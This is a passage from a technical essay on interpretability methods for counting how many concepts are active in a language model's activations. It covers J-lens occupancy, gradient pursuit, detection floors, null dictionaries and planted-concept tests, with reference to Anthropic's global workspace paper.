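| Limit | 2.83 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods therefore end with 2.83c + 1a. The count of two is right, but one of the two vectors is wrong. Orthogonal matching pursuit estimates weights more accurately, but this does not prevent the error, which occurs in the first selection, a step that is the same in both methods.

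The outcome depends on the relative strength of the two concepts. If "horse" is less than about 41 percent as strong as "shark", then "shark" has the highest score, "horse" comes second, and the decomposition is correct. Above that level, "animal" comes first. If the two are equally strong, "animal" alone accounts for the whole activation, and the count falls to one. A modest change in the strength of one concept can change which vectors are counted, or how many, even though both concepts are still present.

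The table also shows why the number of updates can be higher than the number of active vectors. Gradient pursuit can select the same vector more than once, as it does with "shark" in the second and fourth updates. Blumensath and Davies allow this deliberately, because a large product for an already selected vector is a sign that its weight needs further adjustment. Running 25 updates may therefore give fewer than 25 active vectors. The count should include only different vectors with a positive weight.

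### When the greedy choice is reliable

Blumensath and Davies quote a theorem that gives a condition under which greedy methods of this kind select only correct vectors. Suppose the activation is an exact weighted sum of some set of vectors. Each vector outside the set has a closest approximation that is a weighted sum of the vectors in the set. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 for every outside vector, the method selects only vectors from the set.

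"Animal" fails this test because the combination of "shark" and "horse" closest to it gives each a weight of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The condition also becomes harder to meet as more concepts are active. If 25 perpendicular vectors are active, a single inactive vector violates it when its average absolute overlap with them exceeds 0.04. A vocabulary with words for both particular animals and animals in general presumably has many such vectors. The method may still work when the condition is violated, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Real activations also contain much that no small set of J-lens vectors can reproduce, so they don't meet the theorem's starting assumption either.

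Anthropic's researchers found apparent examples of wrong names when they used sparse decomposition to trace how Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The vectors they grouped with the intermediate result 21 included "twent", "26" and "29". They explain that the model's representation of a number becomes more precise from layer to layer, so the pursuit may select a closely related vector at first and the right one a few layers later. Someone who collected the names from all layers could count 21, 26 and 29 as three results when the model was computing only 21.

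A count from sparse decomposition may therefore tend to be more trustworthy than the list of words that comes with it, but the case of equal strengths shows that the count can be wrong too.

### Occupancy

Gradient pursuit does not determine how many vectors to use. Allowing one more can only improve the best possible reconstruction or leave it unchanged, so if accuracy were the only criterion, the answer would always be the largest number permitted. To find a stopping point, Anthropic's researchers compare the J-lens vectors with random directions and define occupancy as

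the value of K at which the marginal improvement in reconstruction from a sparse nonnegative combination of K J-lens vectors falls below that of a same-size control set of random directions.

The comparison with random directions is necessary because they also improve the reconstruction. Among thousands of them, a few will align by chance with the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. If a J-lens vector improves the reconstruction no more than these do, there is little reason to think its concept is present. However, the count also excludes concepts that are present but too weak to outperform the random directions.

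As an invented example, suppose that the first five J-lens vectors explain 2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 percent of the activation's variance, and that each random direction explains 0.5 percent. The first four J-lens vectors do better than chance and the fifth does not, so the occupancy is four. (Read literally, the definition gives five, the value at which the improvement *falls below* the control. At an occupancy of about 25, this hardly matters.)

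Anyone repeating the measurement has a few more decisions to make. "Same-size" could refer to the number of directions available or the number in the combination, so matching both is safest. The random directions can start from the whole activation or from the remainder left by the J-lens vectors. If they start from the whole activation, the K-th improvements for the two sets are measured on different remainders, so the comparison is less direct. The largest K also has to be well above the expected result, since a search that stops at 25 cannot find an occupancy of 40.

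In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found that occupancy stays near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises and levels off at around 25 across the workspace layers. The rise occurs at the depth where, by their other statistics, the workspace starts.

The figure of 25 is a median over positions, so about half of the positions have a higher occupancy. The researchers note that the value varies across contexts, so it is not a fixed number of slots that the model fills at every token.

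The definition also makes the count of 25 imprecise, so it is best treated as an estimate of how many vectors contribute more than chance. Because of how the stopping point is defined, the J-lens vectors near it are barely more useful than random directions. If their contributions decline slowly, the twenty-fourth and twenty-sixth vectors differ little, and a slightly stronger or weaker control could change the count by several vectors.

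### The share of variance

Anthropic's researchers also measured how much of an activation these vectors account for. At each of five workspace layers, they set K to the median occupancy and calculated the fraction of variance that the K J-lens vectors explain. They then subtracted the fraction explained by a random control set of the same size, and the difference never exceeded 10 percent.

The reported figure is the variance explained by the J-lens vectors minus the variance explained by random directions. If the J-lens vectors explained 17 percent of the variance at some layer and random directions explained 9 percent, the reported figure would be 8 percent. The methods section of the same paper gives a looser version of the claim, that the J-space component never accounts for more than 10 percent of total activation variance. A researcher comparing another model with Sonnet 4.5 should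 use the version with the control subtracted.

An excess of 10 percent, spread evenly over 25 vectors, would be 0.4 percent each. The vectors that enter first usually contribute more, so many of the later ones must contribute very little. This is another reason to expect the exact count to be sensitive to the control.

The remaining variance does not show how many other concepts are active. It could consist of many weak features or a few strong ones, and some of it may be unrelated to concepts. The J-space can also be important even if it accounts for a small share of the variance, as the swaps with concept vectors showed. Variance measures a component's size, which can differ greatly from its effect on later layers.

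### The number 25 in Anthropic's paper

Readers of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* will meet the number 25 in three places where it has different meanings.

| Use of 25 | What it refers to | How the researchers arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers sampled | Evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100 | They chose it |
| Occupancy | Median number of J-lens vectors that do better than chance at one position and layer | They measured it |
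| Rank cutoff | How high a list word must rank at some workspace layer to count as present | They chose it |

Only the occupancy is a finding about the model. Sampling 50 layers would show more precisely where the occupancy rises, but there is no reason to expect the plateau to move to 50. Raising the rank cutoff to 50 would probably make more list words count as present without changing the occupancy.

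The paper numbers layers by percentage of depth, so layer 79 lies 79 percent of the way through the model and is not necessarily the seventy-ninth layer. Of 25 evenly spaced layers, 14 fall in the workspace range from 38 to 92, so a word in the main list test has up to 14 chances to rank among the top 25.

The occupancy and the rank cutoff can't be combined, because they come from different procedures. The estimate of about 25 active vectors comes from a decomposition at one layer, while the count of about six unrelated list words among the top 25 comes from scores, with each word taken at its best layer. The two procedures can select different tokens even from the same activation. For example, "horse" passed a threshold of 1, but the decomposition left it out. The two figures therefore don't show that the list takes up six of 25 places and that something else fills the other 19.

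The researchers based their usual maximum of 25 vectors per decomposition on the occupancy they had measured, so later decompositions that return 25 vectors do not confirm that estimate.

### Active features in a sparse autoencoder

For a sparse autoencoder, one could simply count the nonzero strengths that the encoder returns, but their number depends on the training settings.

This is clearest in a TopK autoencoder. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 64, at most 64 features are active, however simple or complex the text. The count can be lower because implementations commonly also set negative strengths to zero. Finding 64 active features at almost every position therefore reflects the choice of k and is almost no evidence of how many concepts are in the model. Retraining the autoencoder with k = 128 could double the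 count without any change to the language model.

Some variants choose the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations. The number of active features can then vary between activations, so one can compare texts, but the average is still fixed in advance.

The value of k may influence which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose activations often contain both "shark" and "horse", but training allows only one active feature. A single direction between the two then gives a better reconstruction than either word's own direction, much as "animal" did in the worked example. An autoencoder with too small a k may therefore merge concepts that often occur together. With a large k, it can use additional features that improve the reconstruction only slightly, and some of these features may not correspond to a concept a person would recognize.

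The result of checking the J-space's occupancy with an autoencoder also depends on k, the number of features active at once. If J-space features made up the same share of active features as of the dictionary, at most about 15 percent, an autoencoder with k = 64 would have at most about ten active, and one with k = 256 would have at most about 38. We couldn't use either figure to check whether 25 is right. The calculation is also rough because the two shares differ. Anthropic's researchers found that J-space features are active less often than average, at least in the second half of the workspace layers, though they are stronger than average when active.

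One way to avoid fixing the count at k is to discard the encoder and run gradient pursuit on the decoder vectors, using a random control to decide when to stop. The encoder computes all the strengths in one pass, whereas gradient pursuit selects vectors one at a time, based on what remains of the activation after each selection, so the two can return different features from the same dictionary. The count is then no longer fixed at readout, but k still affects it through the decoder vectors, which were trained with that limit.

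Researchers can also build a dictionary without training an autoencoder. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) collect activations from a set of prompts and add to the dictionary those that matching pursuit approximates worst with the vectors already in it. This avoids the substantial cost of training an autoencoder, which, they note, leads most academic researchers to rely on ones released by others. However, the count means something different here, because each vector in the dictionary is a complete activation from some earlier text. If a researcher applied the method to an activation already in the dictionary, matching pursuit would select that one vector and stop, giving a count of one however many concepts the activation contained.

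## When the procedure misses concepts it could name

A count can leave out an active concept even when the dictionary contains the right vector for it. Suppose "shark" and "horse" are both active. The search may stop before it reaches "horse", exclude "horse" because its contribution is no larger than chance would produce, or return "animal" in place of both.

| Cause | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
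| Maximum count | Forty vectors are active, but the search ends at 25 | Raise the maximum until the count stops changing |
| Detection floor | "Horse" is active but does no better than the best random direction | Compare with a null dictionary, and plant concepts of known strength |
| Overlapping vectors | "Animal" alone reproduces "shark" plus "horse" | Recount without "animal", and plant concepts that overlap |

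All three errors lower the count without any change in the model, and a control for one does little to detect the others.

### The maximum count

The simplest check is to rerun the count with a higher maximum. If maximums of 25, 50, 100 and 200 give counts of 25, 41, 41 and 41, only the first count was limited by the maximum. If the count keeps rising with the maximum, the stopping rule has no effect. With a greedy method, one long search is enough for all these comparisons, because the first 25 selections are the same whether the search continues to 50 or 200.

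A rank cutoff is harder to check, because it can exclude a word even when the count is far below the cutoff. The words under study compete for the top 25 places with every other token in the vocabulary, and one word can bring in many related ones, as the readouts after the single word "shark" showed. If enough of these related words rank ahead of "horse", it falls outside the top 25, and the researcher finds one list word although the cutoff would have allowed 25. Only about six unrelated list words rank in the top 25, but the cutoff may still have excluded others.

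The remedy is to raise the cutoff and subtract the count expected by chance at each cutoff. If ranks were random, about 0.8 of 80 list words would fall in the top 1,000 of 100,000 tokens at any one layer. Taking each word's best rank over 14 independent layers would raise this to about ten. But common words tend to score higher than rare ones, so control words that never appear in the prompt give a better estimate of the chance count. Anthropic's researchers included such words when they varied their cutoff.

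Pooling over layers also raises the limit. At one layer, at most 25 words of an 80-word list can rank in the top 25. For lists drawn from a single category, such as animals, the procedure still counted nearly all 80 words as present. This is possible because a word needs to rank in the top 25 at only one of the 14 layers, which together have 350 places.

A low maximum also moves active vectors into the remainder. When Anthropic's researchers split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, they used 16 J-lens vectors, so any contribution from a seventeenth went into the remainder. Swapping remainders still brought the new concept into the model's five most likely outputs in 5 percent of trials, but this fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values in all layers. They conclude that later layers had written the concept back into the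 J-space. Active vectors excluded by the limit of 16 might also have contributed, and repeating the split with 32 would show whether they did.

Studies are hard to compare when they set different maximums for the number of directions. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, a post on LessWrong, reports that 200 J-lens directions account for 6.1 percent of concept vectors in Llama 3.3 70B. Its author takes the closeness to Anthropic's 6 to 7 percent as a sign of a faithful replication, but Anthropic used only 16 directions. Sixteen of the post's directions would probably explain much less than 6.1 percent. Even 200 random directions would explain about 2.4 percent in Llama's 8,192 dimensions.

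### The weakest contribution a count can detect

Every rule for excluding chance matches also excludes some weak concepts. The detection floor is the weakest contribution distinguishable from chance under the rule. For occupancy, the random control sets this floor, because the count stops when adding another J-lens vector improves the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction.

To calculate the floor, let r be the activation and u a random direction, both scaled to length one. The share of the activation's variance that u explains is the square of their dot product, (r·u)². In a space of d dimensions, the shares explained by any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random direction explains 1/d on average. With d = 4,096, this is 0.024 percent.

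The search does not pick J-lens vectors at random, however. It picks the best one in the dictionary, so the comparison should allow for the best of many random directions. The dot product r·u behaves almost like a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The probability that it exceeds some value t is therefore at most about exp(−dt²/2). Among n random directions, the expected number that exceed t is at most about

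n · exp(−dt²/2)

This falls to one when dt²/2 = ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for t² gives the share of variance that the best direction can be expected to explain:

t² = 2 ln(n) / d

With n = 100,000 and d = 4,096, the formula gives 0.56 percent, slightly above the typical value of about 0.46 percent. Half a percent is a reasonable approximation, and is about twenty times what a random direction explains when it isn't selected for fit.

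These sizes are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the width of its models, but they are realistic for an open model of moderate size. The J-lens matrices in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection on Hugging Face, are 4,096 by 4,096. The floor depends far more on the width d than on the vocabulary size n. Doubling d halves the floor, while doubling n from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by only 6 percent.

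With a floor of 0.46 percent, the count could miss many active concepts. Suppose that 300 concepts are active at equal strength, and that their vectors are mutually orthogonal and make up the whole activation. Each concept then explains 0.33 percent of the variance, less than the best random direction does, so the procedure may well return a count of zero. If only 100 such concepts were active, each would explain 1 percent and all of them would be counted.

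A larger sample of text would not lower the floor, because the comparison takes place within a single activation. Averaging many activations that share a concept would lower it, because the unrelated parts partly cancel. But the result would describe what those activations have in common rather than how many concepts are active at one position.

### What "same-size" leaves open

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not specify whether the search picks the best directions from a "same-size" random control as large as the dictionary, or whether the control is only K directions drawn at random. At the illustrative sizes, the floor for the first vector is about 0.5 percent with selection and 0.024 percent without.

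Selecting from both sets is the fairer comparison, because without selection in the control, even a meaningless dictionary would appear to contain active concepts. The best of 100,000 meaningless vectors explains about 0.46 percent of the variance, far more than a direction drawn at random does. A rough calculation suggests that the search could accept several hundred of them before the improvement from each new one fell below 0.024 percent.

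That calculation also suggests that the researchers used a control with selection. In the workspace layers, the J-lens vectors spread out over most of the space, so the inactive ones should produce many chance matches. A control without selection would then probably have given an occupancy in the hundreds, but the reported plateau is around 25. The inference is not certain, because inactive J-lens vectors are not random directions and may overlap with activations less than random ones do.

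The choice of control also affects the estimated share of variance. By a similar estimate, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions explain roughly 8 percent of an activation, while 25 directions drawn blindly explain 0.6 percent. Anthropic's researchers report that the J-lens vectors explain at most 10 percent more than the control. The J-lens vectors' own share could therefore be up to about 18 percent if the control used the best random directions, or up to about 11 percent if it used blindly drawn ones.

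Anyone repeating the measurement should check the released code first, but its documentation does not settle the question. The README of *jacobian-lens*, the paper's companion code, describes how to fit the lens, apply it and display the readouts, but does not describe an occupancy count, gradient pursuit or a random control. It also labels the code an unmaintained reference implementation, so a later version is unlikely to add them. The safest course is to run both controls and report both counts, along with the number of random directions in each.

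### When one vector replaces two

The procedure can miss even a concept far above the detection floor if another vector overlaps with that concept's vector. In the earlier example, a stood for "shark", b for "horse" and c = (a + b)/√2 for "animal". If "shark" and "horse" are both active at strength 1, the activation a + b equals √2 c, or about 1.41c. The search selects "animal" alone, which accounts for the whole activation, so it counts one concept instead of two.

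Raising the maximum or lowering the floor does not help, because there is nothing left to find after "animal". A better search method would not help either. Even an exhaustive search for the smallest set of vectors would return "animal" alone, because that one vector is enough to reproduce the activation. The activation would be exactly the same if only "animal" were active, at a strength of 1.41.

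When many concepts are active, the procedure can miss them even if any two vectors overlap only slightly. Suppose that sixteen animals are active at strength 1, with vectors at right angles, and that the vector for "animal" is equally close to all of them. Its cosine with each (their dot product, since all the vectors have length one) is only 0.25. But its reading is 4, while each individual animal's is 1, and it accounts for the whole activation, so the count falls from sixteen to one.

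A researcher can detect such cases by removing a selected vector from the dictionary and counting again. Without "animal", the search finds "shark" and "horse" in a + b, and the count rises to two. It would also rise to two if only "animal" had been active, so the test does not show which description is right. But it does show that the activation is compatible with both, so the researcher can report a range of one to two. In a real vocabulary, the researcher has to remove close variants such as "animals" at the same time, or the search will select one of them instead.

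### A worst-case guarantee for greedy selection

Blumensath and Davies's condition for reliable greedy selection requires checking every inactive vector against the active ones. A standard result in signal processing needs only one number, μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two different vectors in the dictionary.

Suppose that k words are active and that the strongest has strength z. Each of the other k − 1 words can lower its reading by at most μz, so the reading is at least z − (k − 1)μz. An inactive word has a reading of at most kμz. The search is certain to pick an active word if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which is the same as

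k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

With orthogonal matching pursuit, the remainder after each step is still a weighted sum of the same k vectors, so the argument applies again until the search has found all k.

| Dictionary | Largest cosine μ | Active concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap possible for 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions | about 0.015 | 33 |
| Independent random vectors of the same number and size | about 0.10 | 5 |
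| Dictionary with μ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "Shark", "horse" and "animal" | 0.71 | 1 |

The figure of 0.015 comes from the Welch bound, which limits how far apart a given number of vectors can be. Even an ideal dictionary of these sizes therefore guarantees recovery of only 33 concepts. A real vocabulary has near-duplicates such as "limit" and "Limit", whose vectors may well have a cosine above 0.5, and one pair that similar reduces the guarantee to a single concept. The theorem almost certainly doesn't guarantee that a J-lens count is correct at an occupancy of around 25.

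Such a count can still be right, because the guarantee assumes the worst case. It assumes that every active word overlaps with the same inactive word by the full amount μ and in the same direction. Most overlaps are much smaller than the largest one and have different signs, so they tend to cancel.

Suppose 25 words are active at strength 1 and the dictionary consists of independent random vectors. A typical overlap is about 0.016, and 25 overlaps of random sign add up to about √25 × 0.016, or 0.08. The highest reading among 100,000 inactive words is then about 0.34, while the active words have readings near 1. The search will therefore almost certainly choose correctly, although in the worst case overlaps of 0.10 could give an inactive word a reading of 2.5, well above the active ones.

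For random vectors, the procedure starts to fail badly only when k approaches d/(2 ln n), which is about 180 here. At that point, each word's share of the variance, 1/k, has fallen to the detection floor. The two limits coincide because the same chance overlaps between vectors cause both.

Activations from real text probably lie somewhere between these cases. Concepts that occur together are often related, and the overlaps between related concepts do not cancel. A passage about a farm may activate "horse", "cow" and "sheep", and all three raise the reading for "animal". Neither the worst-case theorem nor the calculation for random vectors describes this situation well, so a researcher has to test the actual dictionary.

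### Null dictionaries

A null dictionary is a set of meaningless vectors that a researcher puts through the same procedure as the real dictionary. Its results depend on which properties the two share.

| Null dictionary | What it shares with the real one | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random vectors | Number of vectors | Too strict if the real vectors occupy few dimensions |
| Rotated copy | Number of vectors and every overlap between them | Too lenient if activations favour certain directions |
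| Covariance-matched random vectors | How much the vectors vary in each direction | Too strict if the favoured directions encode concepts |

Independent random vectors are the easiest to make, but in 4,096 dimensions almost all of them are nearly at right angles to each other, whereas the vectors for "shark" and "sharks" presumably are not. A dictionary full of near-duplicates has fewer separate chances of matching an activation, which lowers the floor modestly. If 100,000 vectors amounted to only 10,000 distinct directions, the formula would give 0.45 percent instead of 0.56 percent.

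The number of dimensions the vectors span matters more. Suppose the whole dictionary lies within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. If those dimensions have no special relation to an activation, the dictionary can explain on average only 100/4,096 of it, or 2.4 percent, however many vectors the search selects. The best 25 of 100,000 independent random vectors can explain roughly 8 percent, so comparing the dictionary with them is unfair and may make the count too low. This could be relevant to the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, where the J-lens vectors lie in few dimensions and the reported occupancy is near zero.

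A rotated copy avoids this problem. One draws a random rotation of the space, Q, and applies it to every vector in the dictionary. Since a rotation changes no lengths or angles,

(Qa) · (Qb) = a · b

and "shark" overlaps with "sharks" and "animal" exactly as much as before. But the rotated "shark" no longer points in the direction associated with sharks. If the real dictionary and the rotated copy give the same count, the count is no evidence that the vectors' meanings had anything to do with the result.

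Anthropic's researchers used a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors in a different experiment, which tested whether some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, are specialized for passing on J-lens vectors. They scored each head on how strongly it amplifies a set of vectors and how faithfully it copies them. Then they selected the top 1 percent of heads separately for the J-lens vectors, the rotated copy and several other sets. The heads selected for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for the rotated copy. Rotation preserves the number of vectors and the overlaps between them, so neither can explain the difference. The paper mentions only random directions as a comparison for occupancy.

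Rotation removes any tendency of the J-lens vectors to align with the directions in which activations vary most. A researcher may want to keep that alignment in the null, since it may arise for reasons unrelated to any particular word. Without it, the floor may be too low and the count too high. Covariance-matched random vectors preserve it because they are drawn from a distribution with the same pattern of variation as the real vectors. Anthropic's researchers used a baseline of this kind to judge how sharply the decoder vectors of an autoencoder with a million features concentrate on a few tokens. This null is stricter for counting, and may be too strict. If the model uses its most variable directions to encode concepts, a researcher using this null would attribute some real content to chance.

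Running all three gives a range of counts, which is more informative than any single count. Fixing the random vectors in advance also helps. The developer of the Olmo lenses used the same 32 random directions at every stage of the model's training, so that differences between stages could not come from the directions. A researcher comparing layers or models of equal width can likewise reuse one null dictionary, then repeat the comparison with a few other random draws to see how much the counts vary.

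Null dictionaries also help interpret shares of variance, which mean little without such a comparison. At the illustrative sizes, the best 16 of 100,000 random vectors would explain about 5.5 percent of any vector, close to the 6 to 7 percent of concept vectors that 16 J-lens vectors explain. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 is wider than 4,096 dimensions, the random share is smaller, at about 1.4 percent for a width of 16,384. The swap experiments are much better evidence that the J-space part matters, because they would not have worked so well with random vectors.

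### Published tests with known answers

With natural text, nobody knows how many concepts are active, so it is hard to tell whether a low count is wrong. Some researchers have studied tasks where they know at least some of what the model has to represent.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Each sentence has three known attributes: the repeated name, the other name and which of the two comes first. The researchers used labels for these attributes to build a supervised dictionary, with vectors for their possible values, and confirmed that it could reconstruct and control the relevant activations. They found all three attributes represented at once in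 one attention head, so a count of only two for that activation would be too low.

They then compared this dictionary with ones that sparse autoencoders had learned without labels. The autoencoders found interpretable features for the task but controlled the model's answers less successfully. When two concepts were relevant, the autoencoders also tended to learn only the stronger one, even if it was only slightly stronger. The researchers call this feature occlusion. They reproduced it in toy models whose true features they knew, so it may not be specific to GPT-2 or this task.

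Feature occlusion resembles the detection floor but happens at a different stage. In feature occlusion, the autoencoder fails to learn a vector for the weaker concept, so a later search cannot select one. With a J-lens, the vector exists, but the search may still miss it. Both cases can produce a low count, but a researcher can tell them apart by checking whether the dictionary contains a vector that responds to the missing attribute.

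Makelov and colleagues also describe a test that can show whether a decomposition has missed something important. They replace the reconstructed part of an activation with an average reconstruction, keep the remainder, and let the model continue. If the model can still do the task, the remainder must contain information relevant to the task, whether or not the reconstruction also contains it. For comparison, they replace the whole activation with an average one, which removes everything specific to the sentence. A researcher could apply the same test to a J-lens count by removing every vector that the count returned and checking whether the model still handles "horse".

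Anthropic's researchers looked for information outside the J-space using a readout rather than an intervention. For each of several properties, such as verb tense, they made a readout vector from the difference between average activations with and without the property. They then removed the vector's J-space component, found using 25 J-lens vectors. In past-tense sentences, the tense reading rose by about six standard deviations, yet the token "past" ranked far down the list. The count would therefore miss the tense even though "past" has its own J-lens vector. The researchers interpret this as a difference in how the model represents the property, rather than a weak signal along the "past" vector. If they are right, a lower detection floor would not help much.

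In another experiment, the researchers told the model which concepts to hold, asking it to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying an unrelated sentence. Words for both appeared in the J-lens readout at one token, and words for neither appeared at another. Over many trials, when one of the two concepts was among the ten highest-ranked readouts, the other was there too in 46 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. When a concept is missing, the count may have overlooked it, or the model may not have represented it at that token. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to put the concepts into the activation themselves.

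### A planted-concept test

Planting concepts directly also catches errors in the code. If a count fails to recover a single strong vector the researcher has just added, something is wrong with the setup. The developer of the Olmo lenses made four wrong attempts at reproducing the standard method, partly because of confusion over which activation counts as a given layer's. All four returned plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the mistakes.

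The following procedure is a proposal, not a published protocol.

1. Record a few hundred activations from ordinary text at the layer of interest, and count the active vectors in each. These activations serve as the background.
2. For each background, draw 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 words at random from the dictionary, leaving out words the first count returned and their close variants.
3. Add the vectors for these words to the background, with strengths drawn from the weights that decompositions of real activations produce.
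4. Run the count again, with a maximum of several hundred vectors.
5. Record how many planted words the count returns, and how many vectors it returns that belong neither to the planted words nor to the original count.
6. Repeat with new words and backgrounds, then plot the number recovered against the number planted.

Real activations are a better background than random noise because they have the strong directions and overlaps that make counting difficult. The altered activation doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model, so this check takes little compute and tests only the counting procedure.

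If the procedure recovers everything, the plot is a straight line. The point where it flattens shows how many concepts of this strength the procedure can report. If it flattens at about 25 and the count on ordinary text is also about 25, that count may reflect the procedure's limit, and more concepts could be active. If the line stays straight up to 60, a count of 25 on ordinary text probably misses few concepts of similar strength.

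Every such plot needs to state the strengths because they greatly affect the result. The table shows what a simple calculation predicts for 100,000 independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, when the rule counts each planted word whose reading is higher than that of the best random direction. In the middle column, the planted words together make up 10 percent of the activation's variance, however many there are. In the right column, each word has 1 percent of the background's variance, so adding words increases the total.

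| Words planted | Recovered, fixed total | Recovered, fixed strength per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 23 |
| 50 | 3 | 41 |
| 100 | 1 | 57 |

With a fixed total, 25 planted words explain 0.4 percent each, slightly less than the floor. About ten still pass because the background happens to raise their readings. With 100 words, each explains 0.1 percent, and almost none pass. With a fixed strength per word, the same rule finds 57 of the 100, and the number found is still rising. When strengths vary from word to word, as they presumably do in real activations, the strongest words can stay above the floor, so the curve is more likely to level off than to fall.

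Strengths taken from real decompositions, as in the third step, are biased because they come only from vectors that the count accepted. They leave out the weak concepts that the count may be missing, so it is worth repeating the test at a half and a quarter of the original strengths. Halving a vector's strength reduces its share of the variance to about a quarter, so even these modest reductions can move many words below the floor.

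Random words also make the test too easy because few of them are closely related. A second set of trials should plant groups such as "shark", "horse" and "eagle" while the dictionary also contains "animal". If the procedure recovers ten unrelated words but only four from a single category, overlap between the vectors is a more likely cause of the misses than the floor. The output will often show which words the procedure used in place of the missing ones.

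Finally, a concept in a real activation may not match its dictionary entry exactly, as a planted J-lens vector does. Planting concept vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about sharks" would make the test more realistic. Only about 6 to 7 percent of such a vector's variance lies in the J-space. Even if all of that lay along a single J-lens vector, the concept vector would have to make up about 7 percent of the activation's variance for that part to reach a floor of 0.46 percent. A procedure that recovers 25 planted J-lens vectors may therefore recover far fewer concepts in the form the model uses.

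## Concepts for which the dictionary has no vector

A planted-concept test can only use concepts that have a vector in the dictionary. If an activation represents photosynthesis and the dictionary has no vector for that word, the count will miss it whatever the threshold, maximum or search method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this case for a question whose unspoken intermediate step is photosynthesis. The closest entry in the J-lens readout is "phot", the first piece of the word.

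The cause is the way the readout ranks tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the score of a token w, before the softmax, as

score(w) = ⟨d(w), h⟩ / r

Here h is the activation, d(w) is the J-lens vector for token w with the weights of the final normalization built in, and r is a positive number that is the same for every token. The ranking therefore depends only on the dot product of h with each token's vector, and it never includes a word that doesn't have its own token.

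It is hard to compute a J-lens vector in the same way for a word of several tokens. The model outputs a score for a single token, and one can take the slope of that score. The probability of "photosynthesis" also depends on how likely the later tokens are after "phot", so the calculation would have to generate the first tokens before taking the slope for the rest.

### What single tokens leave out

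| Missing content | Example | What a single-token readout can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer word | Photosynthesis | "phot" |
| Phrase | Prompt injection | "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries |
| Number | Twenty-two, if each digit is a token | At best the digit "2" |
| Relation | A spider has eight legs | "spider", "legs" and "eight" |
| Feature with several dimensions | Position in the week | Names of single days |
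| Content with no word | The loop variable in code that counts down | Unrelated tokens |

These gaps can lower the count, raise it, or leave it unchanged. "Photosynthesis" may add no vector, or one with a misleading name. "Prompt injection" can add two vectors for one concept, and a reader has to recognize that they belong together. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the number example and says a model likely has a direction for twenty-two even if its tokenizer splits the number into digits.

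Relations are a different problem, because a list of active vectors can omit them even when every word involved has a vector. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same three concepts, so the same list would fit both. Anthropic's researchers describe the J-lens readout as a bag of concepts and consider it plausible that the model adds structure to it, for example by assigning roles. It is unclear how much such structure should add to a count. One could count who chased whom as a fourth item, or count only the three concepts and report that the method ignores relations.

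The researchers also could not interpret some readouts. They do not know whether the tokens reflect noise in the averaged Jacobian, concepts without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognize, and they have not measured how often such readouts occur. An unintelligible vector can still add one to the occupancy if it improves the reconstruction more than a random direction does.

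Even a concept with its own token may lack a suitable vector. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector of a word in the prompt for that of another word. The answer changed accordingly in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. They suggest that the model may either compute with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for "three" or "four". The review suggests how such a mismatch could arise more generally. If only one part of the model ever produces a concept and only one other part reads it, there is little reason for the two to use the direction that the rest of the model shares.

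### Features that need several dimensions

The missing concepts discussed so far could each, in principle, have had a single vector. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied features that need more than one. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that do not occur together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location, while poodle and beagle are parts of a dog-breed feature that do not occur together. A feature that does not split in either way is irreducible, and it makes sense to treat it as one unit with several dimensions.

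The days of the week are an example. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found the days arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another. In GPT-2 they also found a circle for the years of the twentieth century. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other. If one coordinate is 0.62 on a circle of radius 1, the other must be about 0.78 or −0.78. The researchers also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results suggest that these models use them to do arithmetic with days and months.

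Suppose a dictionary has one vector for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a circle. An activation at "Monday" has a reading of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Sunday and Tuesday, and a sparse decomposition correctly returns Monday alone. But if the activation lies halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the circle, the decomposition returns both, each with a weight of 0.55, although the model is using one feature. Positions between days may be meaningful, since Engels and colleagues report that the circle of days in Mistral 7B reflects a continuous notion of time.

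If the dictionary contained only "Monday", it would cover one of the circle's two dimensions. Sunday and Tuesday would both have a reading of 0.62, so they would be indistinguishable, and the information that separates them would stay in the remainder. A researcher who searches the remainder one direction at a time could find part of this feature without recognizing the circle.

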